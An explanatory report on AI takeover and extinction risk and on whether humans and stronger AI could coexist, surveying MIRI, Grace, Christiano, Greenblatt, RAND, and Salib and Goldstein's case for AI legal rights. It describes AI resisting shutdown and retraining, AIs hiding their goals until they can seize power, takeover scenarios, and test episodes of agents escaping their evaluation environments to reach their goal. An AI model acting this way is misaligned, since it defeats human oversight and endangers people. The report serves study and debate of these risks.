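# Can humans and advanced AI coexist, and how should the risk of extinction be weighed against other long-run futures?

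## What would coexistence mean, and what are the other possible futures?

Computer scientists, philosophers, economists and lawyers disagree about how people would fare alongside artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than they are. Some expect humans to go extinct. Others think that trade, law, competition or good design could let both survive. Refusing or waiting to build such AI is also dangerous. The philosopher Bostrom (2026) describes the choice in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as one "between different risky trajectories".

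Bostrom points out that without superintelligence, about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and humanity stays exposed to dangers that new technologies other than AI will probably increase. Superintelligence could itself bring disaster, but it could also cure diseases, reverse ageing and help prevent wars. Bostrom compares building it to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease, whereas other writers have compared it to Russian roulette. The operation may kill the patient at once, but without it his risk of death rises every month.

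The danger of the operation represents transition risk, the one-off risk of disaster when advanced AI arrives. The untreated disease represents background risk, the yearly risk people face while they remain in their present situation. One weakness of the comparison is that a patient decides about his own body, while a few companies or governments could launch superintelligence on everyone's behalf. A trajectory is the whole course of civilisation from now on.

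### The main terms

Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) follows OpenAI's charter in defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable tasks. The difference matters because some arguments for coexistence work for AGI but fail for anything much stronger.

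As of December 2026, no publicly available system is a superintelligence in this sense, though the leading laboratories have stronger models that they have not released. The best public models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. It also writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research. Methods for aligning and monitoring these models remain imperfect.

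Misaligned AI is AI whose goals or behaviour differ from what the people who built or use it intend. It need not be hostile to people, and authors assume different degrees of misalignment. Salib and Goldstein count as misaligned a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by forty per cent, if the owner would gladly replace it with one that overlaps by eighty. The economist Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, assumes an AI that gives human welfare no weight. His example is a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible and cares about people only because they own the zinc it needs.

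Four further terms often get mixed up: extinction, AI takeover, disempowerment and existential catastrophe.

Extinction is the death of every human being, whether or not AI systems remain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that a disaster could kill billions without causing extinction, because people live in scattered places and do not all depend on the same infrastructure. Extinction could also happen without AI. In one of the twelve possible outcomes that the physicist Max Tegmark described in his book *Life 3.0*, summarised in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), humanity destroys itself with nuclear weapons or biotechnology before anyone builds a superintelligence.

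An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems seize control of the world against human wishes. Extinction may or may not follow. In Tegmark's "zookeeper" scenario, for example, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans around, and they feel like zoo animals.

Disempowerment is a lasting state in which humans survive but can no longer decide their own future. A takeover could produce it, but so could a long series of ordinary decisions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe firms and governments handing over work and judgement to machines that do both better, until people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. This scenario doesn't require any AI system to plot against people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) treats such gradual scenarios as a new class, distinct from older accounts in which AI systems seize power rapidly.

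Existential catastrophe is the broadest of the four terms. Sienicki and Sienicki, drawing on work by Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord, use it for the permanent destruction or drastic curtailment of humanity's future potential. Extinction is the obvious case, but a war that wrecked industrial society would also qualify if the survivors farmed for thousands of years without ever rebuilding it. People would still be alive and no machine would rule them, but humanity would have lost most of its potential.

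The word "potential" involves a value judgement. Kulveit and colleagues count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe even if quality of life never falls below today's, because people could no longer direct resources to ends they chose. Someone who cares mainly about how well lives go could reasonably disagree. The term's breadth also affects how to read forecasts. The 2023 survey of AI researchers that Salib and Goldstein cite combined extinction and similarly bad outcomes in one question, so the results don't estimate the probability of extinction alone.

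### Three grades of coexistence

Coexistence here means a lasting state in which people live tolerable lives alongside AI more capable than they are. This definition leaves open who is in charge, and much of the apparent disagreement about whether coexistence is possible arises because authors assume different answers to that question. It helps to separate three grades of coexistence.

Under *shared control*, people can still correct, restrict or replace AI systems, and can change the arrangement if it goes wrong, without having to supervise every action. In Tegmark's "libertarian utopia", humans and superintelligences live peacefully thanks to property rights. This is a version of shared control only if people have enough power to uphold those rights.

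Under *secure dependence*, people are safe and may be very well off, but they could not take back control. Tegmark describes a "benevolent dictator", an AI that openly runs society under strict rules that most people welcome, and a "protector god", an AI that steers events so discreetly that many people doubt it exists.

Under *sufferance*, people survive because their survival happens to suit the AI, or at least does not get in its way. The zookeeper's humans are in this position, and it is doubtful that their lives count as tolerable. Sufferance differs from secure dependence in the AI's goals. A benevolent dictator protects people because it aims at their welfare, whereas an AI that merely finds them useful has no reason to protect them once it finds something more useful.

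Secure dependence and sufferance both meet the definition of disempowerment, so a future can involve both coexistence and disempowerment. This overlap is awkward but hard to avoid, because humans can survive without being in charge.

Most authors who call coexistence achievable mean shared control. Sienicki and Sienicki use the word "coexistence" only for arrangements in which humans can still effectively correct, restrict and replace AI. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, want designers to build human agency into the structure of AI systems. They doubt that a superintelligence would cooperate if it had been trained as though the world were a fixed source of feedback.

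Salib and Goldstein also envision something close to shared control. They propose that human law should let AIs make contracts, own property and sue, but withhold rights that would make them harder to keep in check, such as a right to copy themselves without oversight. Their argument applies to what they call moderate-power AI, which is too strong for people to control easily but still has something to lose in a fight and to gain from trade. They say that cooperation with an AI with no such limits is impossible.

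Thompson defends a much lower grade of coexistence, in which humans live on the AI's sufferance. He starts with an AI that people can still punish for stealing, then removes people's advantages one at a time. When people can neither punish the AI nor flee to a rival, he expects a sufficiently patient AI to behave like a rational autocrat, taking some but not all of what they produce. He counts that as avoiding catastrophe, but acknowledges that human welfare gets worse with each step.

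At the other end, *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would not even tolerate humans. MIRI expects a superintelligence with the wrong goals to use the planet in ways that people could not survive. It wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence until developers can make it "alignable", which leaves room for some kind of coexistence later.

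MIRI and Thompson contradict each other, since both are discussing a misaligned superintelligence and only Thompson expects survivors. MIRI and Salib and Goldstein differ more in tone than in substance, because the AI that Salib and Goldstein hope to trade with is weaker than the one MIRI fears. Thompson could agree with Kulveit and colleagues on every fact about a future under a rational autocrat, while one side called it a reprieve and the other a catastrophe. Bostrom is harder to classify, because he hopes for a superintelligence that advises people, speeds up medicine and steadies world affairs, which would fit either shared control or secure dependence.

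### Four kinds of trajectory

These grades describe where things might settle. A wider classification is useful for comparing whole paths, including those without AI. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) sorts the possible courses of civilisation into four types.

On a *status quo* trajectory, civilisation may change but stays broadly recognisable to people alive now. United Nations projections for the world population in 2100 run from roughly 9.5 to 13.5 billion, and Baum and colleagues would count any path in that range as status quo.

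They doubt that any such trajectory can last, for several reasons. The Sun is growing warmer and larger, and will make Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years. Major extinction events have been frequent enough in Earth's history that a civilisation like today's would be unlikely to survive another billion years anyway. Agriculture and industry have each transformed human life, and the present speed of technological and social change suggests that another transformation may come relatively soon.

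The astronomical reason is close to certain, but it has little bearing on a decision about AI this century, since a civilisation that lasted another hundred million years would have plenty of time to reconsider. The argument from rapid change does bear on the decision, but it depends much more on judgement. Baum and colleagues admit that they may be underestimating how durable the present order is, but add that people living inside it are at least as likely to overestimate its durability.

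On a *catastrophe* trajectory, one or more events do civilisation serious harm. Extinction is the simplest case to analyse. If some people survive, the long-run result depends on what they can rebuild. Baum and colleagues tentatively think that survivors would probably keep or recover farming, helped by libraries and modern crop varieties. They are much less sure about industry, and think survivors are about as likely to recover it as not. Recovery might be hard because industry arose independently only once, in Britain, and people have already burned the fossil fuels that were easiest to extract. But ruined cities would hold a great deal of refined metal. A single industrial revolution is too little evidence to support a firmer estimate.

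On a *technological transformation* trajectory, a breakthrough puts civilisation on a fundamentally different course. The breakthrough could be in AI, advanced biotechnology, or manufacturing that assembles materials atom by atom. The change could be for the better or the worse, and Baum and colleagues even consider futures in which technology makes the average life so miserable that not existing would be preferable.

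On an *astronomical* trajectory, civilisation spreads beyond Earth. The potential scale is enormous, because the galaxy may hold billions or tens of billions of Earth-like planets and the stars will shine for about a hundred trillion years. In the long run, though, the civilisation could grow at most with the cube of time, not exponentially, because expanding in all directions at some top speed fills a sphere, whose volume rises with the cube of its radius.

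The types overlap, since a breakthrough in AI could lead to catastrophe or to expansion into space. The term "human civilization" can also mislead, because Baum and colleagues use it for any civilisation that traces back to the present human population, including one run by machines that people built. By this definition, human civilisation could flourish after the last human had died. They also mention that technology might replace humanity with something superior. "AI successors" are AI systems that carry on civilisation after humans have died out or given up control.

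### Whose interests count, and the end states

How good or bad these futures look depends partly on whose interests count. On the person-affecting view, a choice is better or worse depending on how it affects people who already exist. Bostrom adopts this view in his paper and gives great weight to the deaths that ageing and disease would otherwise cause. He calculates that even a high risk of catastrophe can be worth accepting.

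On the impersonal view, people whose existence depends on the choice also count. The loss from extinction then includes every generation that would have followed, which makes existential risk the central concern.

Most of what these authors argue over falls under the five end states below, which are in no ranked order. This report classes secure dependence, like sufferance, as disempowerment, however content people might be, because flourishing coexistence requires shared control. If an AI wipes out humanity, machines that go on to build a civilisation count as successors, while a machine that only makes paperclips arguably leaves nothing behind. Outside these five, a civilisation might never build superintelligence but keep improving through biotechnology or other means, so a world without superintelligence need not stagnate.

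| End state | Who remains | Who decides the future | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction with nothing left | No humans, and no AI that carries on civilisation | Nobody | War or engineered disease kills everyone before superintelligence exists |
| Extinction with AI successors | AI systems that carry on civilisation | The AI systems | Machines replace people, who accept them as worthy descendants |
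| Disempowerment | Humans and AI | AI systems, or institutions that no longer answer to people | A benevolent dictator, a zookeeper, or gradual loss of influence |
| Stagnation or collapse without AI | Humans, without superintelligence | Humans, with far fewer options | A surveillance state bans research for good, or survivors never rebuild industry |
| Flourishing coexistence | Humans and more capable AI | Humans keep a real share of control | People live well and can still correct or replace AI systems |

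## Would a superintelligence with its own goals leave people alive?

MIRI expects that it would not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, and Nate Soares, its president, make the fullest case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and *The Problem* covers much of the same ground more briefly. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A superintelligence will pursue goals persistently and work around whatever blocks them.
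2. Training does not fix an AI's goals precisely, so its goals will differ from the ones its developers intended.
3. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and harder to reach after a shutdown.
4. To such an AI, people are an obstacle, a raw material, or both.
5. A superintelligence will be able to overpower them.

If all five premises hold, and nothing in the AI's goals favours keeping people around, everyone dies. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace lists the gaps she sees in a very similar argument ("x-risk" means existential risk). She was writing before ChatGPT came out, mostly about systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. She says some of the gaps may have good answers.

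### Would it pursue goals at all?

MIRI's argument rests partly on commercial incentives. Companies want AI that can carry out long projects, which a system that gives up at the first obstacle can't do. The chess program Stockfish has no emotions, yet it fights for every pawn, because doing so is part of searching for winning moves.

Yudkowsky adds an example from 2024 involving OpenAI's o1 model. Testers asked it to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string of text, but the program had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that someone had left open by mistake, started a new copy of the program and had it print the text. Its training had rewarded reasoning that reached correct answers, which also rewarded checking for errors, backtracking and trying another route. Yudkowsky doubts that developers can easily keep those habits for hard problems and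 remove them everywhere else.

Grace objects that "goal-directed" covers several kinds of behaviour. A utility maximiser always takes the action that scores highest on a single measure of how good the world is, so it has a reason to control anything that could affect the score. A thermostat also pushes towards a goal, but it doesn't seek resources to keep the room at the right temperature. Grace thinks many kinds of system are possible between these two. She imagines an AI that plans and forecasts to keep Walmart profitable but never thinks of inventing nanotechnology to manipulate shoppers' brains, because its designers did not build it to behave that way. Buyers might well prefer such a system, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in ways nobody foresaw.

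In one of Grace's scenarios, most demand goes to systems like the GPT and DALL-E of 2022, which turn an input into an output without pursuing a goal. That part of her argument is dated, because the best models now work as agents. But her distinction still matters, because an agent can be very persistent about a piece of software without caring about anything beyond it.

Yudkowsky replies that modest goals are unstable. A lazy AI might find that the laziest course is to build a hard-working AI to serve it, and an AI with a hundred goals will have a use for ever more energy if even one of them is open-ended. These are reasons to expect some drift towards maximising, but they don't show how strong or fast the drift would be. Grace makes a similar point about the older argument that inconsistent agents will make their preferences consistent. An agent with circular preferences among fruits may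 adjust one value to remove a contradiction and end up just as inconsistent as before.

### How closely does training fix the goals?

In MIRI's account, developers grow AI systems more than they design them. They choose a learning algorithm and the data, and the algorithm adjusts a huge network until its outputs score well. Developers don't write the system's goals into the network, and no one can yet reliably tell what those goals are.

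MIRI distinguishes outer alignment, the problem of choosing the right goal, from inner alignment, the problem of getting any chosen goal into the system at all. It considers inner alignment more basic. Its main example is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who like sweet and fatty food. Those tastes once led people to good nutrition, but with modern technology they now lead to junk food. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* draws the same lesson from sweeteners, arguing that an AI trained to be helpful might have some strange inner preference, and that what satisfies it best might be as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

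Tests might not reveal that an AI would seize power if it could. Its behavior when it has no real chance to do so is little evidence of what it would do with one, and even a fairly unintelligent AI that was hiding its goals would behave well until the chance came.

Grace replies that an AI's goals need not match human values exactly. People differ in their values, so "human values" covers a range. Even one person could reach different values depending on how their reflection went. A future run by an AI with values inside that range would be no worse, on average, than one run by some other human. The outcome depends on how far outside the range the AI's values fall, and Grace suspects the distance could be small.

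Yudkowsky had argued years earlier that human value is fragile, because leaving out a single component, such as boredom, might produce a future in which one perfect moment repeats forever. Grace thinks this kind of omission is typical of someone writing a list from memory. A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, but image generators trained on many photographs almost never leave it out.

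This is a good answer to the claim that human values are too complicated for an AI to learn. It is less effective against MIRI's position, which is that an AI can know what people value and still pursue something else. A face generator only has to produce a picture that looks right, but an AI that gives kind answers may have learned only that kind answers score well. Grace accepts that an AI that merely pretended to share its trainers' goals could have almost any goals. The risk therefore depends heavily on how often training produces such AIs.

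Theory alone seems unable to settle whether a superintelligence with its own goals would leave people alive. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who say their critics accuse them of working towards the world's destruction, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer vague theory, parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. The complaint is partly justified for the evolution analogy, since developers can test and retrain a model in ways that natural selection could not, but weaknesses in the argument for danger are not evidence that a superintelligence would be safe.

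The behaviour of 2026 models is only weak evidence on this question. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). Training can evidently leave capable systems pursuing something their developers did not intend, but the episode doesn't show that they have lasting goals of their own, let alone goals they would kill for.

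### Why different goals lead to the same steps

Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different final goals call for many of the same intermediate steps. Suppose an AI's only goal is to prove theorems. It can prove more of them with more computers, so it has a use for chips, energy and land. Being switched off would stop its work, so it has a reason to prevent a shutdown. If its developers retrained it to write music, it would prove fewer theorems, so it also has a reason to resist retraining. The same reasoning applies to an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and neither AI needs a survival instinct to have these reasons.

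Goals that look compatible can still conflict. In Grace's example, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes would satisfy both, but if there isn't enough energy to finish both projects, the two people will compete for it.

Sienicki and Sienicki hold that power-seeking depends on the AI system and the constraints around it, so a capable AI need not seek power or resist intervention. Grace argues that time horizons also matter. Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game doesn't spend that time raising money for better chess training. People rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little reason to train AI that does. An AI has much less reason to take over the world if its goal is easy to satisfy completely or concerns only the near future.

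The idea is therefore most convincing for open-ended goals that stretch far into the future, and nobody knows how common those will be. Even if thousands of systems have modest goals, one very capable system with an open-ended goal could still be dangerous unless the others can restrain it.

### People as obstacles and raw material

MIRI gives three reasons why an AI with such goals would end up killing people. People could threaten its control, above all by building a second superintelligence with different goals. They also depend on air, water, food and sunlight, which the AI could use for something else. Finally, a fast-growing machine economy could give off enough heat and waste to make Earth uninhabitable within months, even if the AI had no interest in people.

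Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that even with plentiful energy in space and asteroids to mine, an indifferent AI would also harvest the living world, as long as it gained more energy than it used in doing so. In his view, people would die even if the AI had no use for their bodies if it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, because Earth would freeze. He also argues that killing people might be easier than watching them forever in case they built a rival.

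*Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the book's online supplement, argues that a superintelligence would have no use for people as workers or trading partners, because humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

### Could it overpower people, and could it kill everyone?

MIRI suggests thinking of a superintelligence as at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. Each week would give them almost two centuries of thinking time. MIRI admits that experiments would not speed up as much, but expects such minds to find ways to get by with fewer of them.

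Grace doubts that intelligence translates into power so directly. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from what millions of other people have discovered, built and organised. Similarly, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. By this reasoning, an AI slightly smarter than any human would be a very valuable scientist, but it would not outdo a whole society. It might also lack money, legal rights, allies and other people's trust, and the people opposing it would have AI tools of their own.

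These points are strong reasons to doubt that one slightly superhuman system could take over. They are much weaker reasons to doubt that MIRI's nation of scientists could, since it is itself a society, and Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing knowledge and coordinating. The speed of progress also matters. A reader commenting on MIRI's essay thinks a takeover would be far harder to predict if there were three years of near-human AGI before anything was obviously superintelligent. That seems right, because people could spend those years studying weaker systems and using them for safety research.

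Overpowering people is also different from killing all of them. In 2025 a team at RAND, an American research organisation that studies national security, examined whether AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, lead author Michael Vermeer explains that the team started out sceptical and concluded that extinction would be extremely hard to bring about but not impossible. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but the team could not rule out extinction through engineered disease or deliberate interference with the climate. None of these scenarios could happen by accident. To succeed, the AI would need all four of these: the aim of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to win human help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep going after society had collapsed.

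The RAND team studied whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try. Their result is mainly evidence against a quick extermination by an AI that people can still fight. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* points out that an AI already in control could take as long as it liked to deal with survivors. MIRI's runaway machine economy also falls outside the study, because it could kill everyone even if no AI aimed to cause extinction.

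### What would it cost to spare people?

If an AI did take over, how much would it give up by leaving people alone? Sunlight gives a rough idea. The Sun shines equally in all directions, so by the time its light reaches Earth's orbit it has spread over a sphere with the area 4πd², where d is the distance from the Sun. Earth blocks a disc of that light with the area πR², where R is Earth's radius. Earth's share is therefore

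πR² ÷ 4πd² = ¼ × (R/d)²

Earth's radius R is 6,370 kilometres and its distance d from the Sun is 149.6 million kilometres, so R/d is about 4.26 × 10⁻⁵. Earth therefore receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. An AI could collect all the rest and leave Earth as bright as it is now.

Keeping people alive without keeping the planet as it is could take even less energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky estimates that eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is around five millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth, although growing their food would take much more.

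Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a comment on Soares's essay that an AI would give up so little by sparing people that it changes the whole question. He guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. Most of what it would lose by sparing people would come from delay, because it would have to expand a little more slowly to keep Earth habitable. Christiano expects the delay to be closer to a month than a year. A month is about eight trillionths of ten billion years. Since the volume a civilisation can reach grows with the cube of time, starting a month late would reduce that volume by roughly three times that fraction, which is still tiny.

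When so few resources are at stake, even a very slight preference about whether people live or die would outweigh them. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and humanity spends far more than that on protecting the environment, honouring gods that many people doubt exist, and many other things it cares about only a little. Christiano thinks preferences form in messy ways, and that nobody has good reason to be confident that an AI would care nothing at all about the civilisation that made it.

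In *The Sun is big* (2024), Yudkowsky replies to a cruder claim, that an uncaring superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. He points out that Earth's share of the sunlight corresponds to $77 of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily send $77 to a stranger, but he won't unless he has a reason to want to. Giving money away at random wouldn't help the stranger either, because there are far more possible ways to spend $77 than Arnault could pay for.

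Some commenters pointed out that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Others replied that he chooses which causes to support, and that humanity would be just one of countless causes an AI might choose.

Yudkowsky's argument and Christiano's are compatible. Keeping people alive would take few of a superintelligence's resources, which might save them if the AI cared about them slightly but would make no difference if it didn't care at all. The dispute is over whether an AI that ended up with the wrong goals would still care about people a little, in a way that led it to keep them alive.

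Soares thinks that getting an AI to care about humans even a tiny bit is nearly as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He also worries that an AI that was fond of humans might replace them with an improved imitation, much as people who set out to preserve nature might well adjust it to suit their own taste.

Another writer, in the discussion thread *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly nice"?*, doubts that inherited kindness would be strong enough to protect people. The writer supposes that AI does pick up some of every human value, and asks how many of your own children would have to face starvation before you killed a dog for meat. The writer suggests that an AI that could turn all available energy into descendants it loved might see people the way a parent in that position would see the dog.

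Another problem is that an AI could care slightly about people and still set aside nothing for them. A billionth of everything within its reach could be an entire galaxy, and an AI with a better use for every extra galaxy would not give one up for something it barely valued. Christiano's argument works best if the AI's other desires become less pressing as it satisfies them, or if it reserves a small share of its resources for minor concerns, as many people do.

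On balance, Christiano makes a convincing case against being nearly certain of extinction. Anyone that confident must also be nearly certain that the AI's concern for people would be absent, misdirected or too weak, and nobody understands how AI preferences form well enough to be that sure. But his argument offers people only a chance of survival, and that chance depends on the AI having a kind of concern for people that nobody knows how to produce on purpose.

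### Why the cost is higher early on

An AI that already commands the Sun's entire output would give up one part in 2.2 billion of it by leaving Earth its sunlight. But at first the AI has only Earth. Its factories, mines and power stations are on the same planet as the people, and leaving enough farmland, clean water and cool air for billions of them would restrict a large part of what it owns.

Conflict between AIs gives them a stronger reason not to protect people. A few extra days of growth matter little to an AI that has won completely, but if two AIs are fighting for control, the one that grows a few days faster may end up with most of what there is. Christiano considers such conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An AI might prefer, other things being equal, that people lived, and still conclude that protecting them would put it at too great a disadvantage.

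A relatively weak AI may be more dangerous in this respect. It might threaten people and carry out the threats to make them back down, or kill them because it had no other way to be sure of keeping power. A far stronger AI could protect itself from people with very little effort.

### How many people would die after a takeover?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, puts numbers on these considerations in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He assumes a takeover has happened and does not estimate how likely one is. He distinguishes three ways people could die.

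- **Deliberate killing.** The AI wants people dead, or wants to change them so drastically that it amounts to killing them. Training might leave an AI with odd preferences about humans because they feature so heavily in it.
- **Conflict during the takeover.** The AI kills people because that helps it win or keep power. Failed attempts along the way could also kill many.
- **Side effects of industrial growth.** The AI's industry makes Earth uninhabitable, and the AI doesn't care enough to protect people from it.

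| Cause | Chance that everyone dies | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects of industrial growth | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| Deliberate killing | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |
| Conflict during the takeover (if growth has not killed everyone) | 5% | About a quarter of people die on average |
| All causes together | About 25% | About half of all people die on average |

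Greenblatt's figure for industrial growth matters most. He thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because it cared about them or because other powerful beings, such as aliens it might one day meet, would reward it. He allows a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, because the AI was impatient, was in a race with rivals, or never got round to acting on it. Multiplying 85 per cent by 80 per cent gives about 70 per cent, which leaves roughly a 30 per cent chance that industrial growth kills a large share of people. Greenblatt lowers this to 25 per cent, partly because the AI might care much more than slightly and partly because it might not want to expand so fast.

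He gives a 25 per cent chance that everyone dies, and in the other 75 per cent of cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die. The overall expected death toll is therefore about half of humanity. Christiano similarly guesses that a takeover would have around a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people.

Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, and his result depends heavily on his 85 per cent estimate that an AI would care about people at least a little. One reader accepted his framework but put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, reasoning that developers who could make an AI care about people in the right way would probably have prevented the takeover as well. With that estimate, a slight motive would save people in only about one takeover in ten. The two therefore reach very different estimates of whether people would survive, though they agree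 on almost everything else, including the resources needed to keep humans alive.

Survival could also fall far short of life as it is now. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a slight motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run the copies on computers, because either would take fewer resources than preserving Earth. He counts the shelter as survival, and the copies too if the people would have agreed to being copied.

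## Could trade and law keep the peace between people and stronger AI?

In Christiano's argument, people survive a takeover because the AI cares about them slightly. Other authors look for protection that would work even if the AI didn't care at all. Most people live safely among companies and strangers who are indifferent to them, because trade is usually more profitable than robbery and courts punish theft. Salib and Goldstein, Thompson, and the blogger Guive Assadi each argue that self-interest could restrain AI in a similar way.

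### Why present law could lead to conflict

Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. The owner can delete it, retrain it or take everything it earns, with the backing of the police and courts. Salib and Goldstein expect companies to replace even a partly misaligned AGI, because the company could make better use of the computing power the AGI spends on its own goals. An AI that expects this has a reason to act before it is replaced. Threatening to punish it does not deter it further, since it already expects the worst outcome. The company also keeps the gains from a shutdown but shares the risk of retaliation with everyone else.

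They model the situation as a game between two players, humans and AIs. Each side can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disable the other for good. Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

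If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by holding back too. So the AIs do better by attacking whatever humans do, and the same reasoning applies to humans. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by holding back.

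The result depends on the payoff from a surprise attack. If it were 2,500 instead of 5,000, neither side would want to attack a peaceful opponent, and the danger would come only from mistrust. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

One obvious remedy is to forbid people from deleting AIs. In Salib and Goldstein's example, people still make the AIs work for them but treat them a little better, so humans get 3,500 of the 5,000 and AIs get 1,500. The AIs prefer that to the 1,000 they would get by rebelling, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But if the total were only 3,999, no split would give the AIs at least 1,000 and humans at least 3,000. Humans also give something up for as long as they protect AIs from deletion, so the AIs would have good reason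 to doubt that the protection will last.

### How contracts change the game

Salib and Goldstein prefer giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, because these rights make trade possible. Even an ordinary sale can be a prisoner's dilemma. The buyer does best by taking the goods without paying, and the seller by taking the money without delivering. If neither trusts the other, there is no sale. Once the injured party can sue, cheating stops being profitable and both sides can gain from the sale.

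People and AIs couldn't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. They could still make ordinary bargains. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. In the model, each such deal gives each side a payoff of 3, while a surprise attack gives the attacker 5,000 but ends the game. If the two sides keep trading instead, each has gained more than that after 1,667 deals.

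This sum gives a gain in the distant future the same weight as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say in a note that discounting the future would generally just mean more rounds of trade, which is too optimistic. If each deal is worth δ times the one before it, with δ slightly below 1, even an endless series of deals is worth only 3 ÷ (1 − δ). That exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999 the series is worth 3,000, so attacking yields more however long trade could last. AIs could meet this condition, because they might make thousands of deals a day and barely discount from one to the next. But the gains from trade have to be large compared with what an attacker could seize.

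Even when both sides would gain more from trade than from fighting, either side should still attack first if it expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant AIs rights early, before they are dangerous. People would be giving up the chance to exploit weak systems, which would make granting them rights a believable sign of peaceful intentions.

They also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. In a 1999 review, about twice as many studies linked trade to peace as found the opposite. This is reasonable evidence that trade discourages violence between groups that need each other, but much weaker evidence that it would restrain a party that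 could win easily and might soon need nothing from the other side.

### What happens when the balance of power shifts

War is wasteful, so two sides can usually find a deal that both prefer to fighting. In Salib and Goldstein's example, war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can therefore expect 40 per cent on average from fighting, so any split that gives both more than that is better than war. Deals can still fail if the two sides misjudge each other's strength, which is one reason Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a general right to privacy.

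Deals can also fail because one side is growing stronger. Suppose the AI's chance of winning a war will soon rise to 90 per cent. It could then expect to get 72 per cent of resources by fighting, and people could expect 8 per cent, so the AI would reject any split that gave people more than 28 per cent. If people foresee this and care mostly about the long run, they do better to fight now, when they can expect 40 per cent. The AI might sincerely promise them half for ever, but nothing would hold it to that promise later. Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's alarm at the growing power of Athens.

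They argue that trade avoids the trap because it increases total resources. That works only if the increase is big enough. If the two sides share equally whatever they gain by trading and not fighting once the AI is stronger, trade would have to add 44 per cent to total resources for people to do as well by waiting as by fighting at once. This might be easy while AI needs people for many kinds of work. But the progress that makes AI stronger also makes human work less valuable to it, so the gains could shrink just when people most need them.

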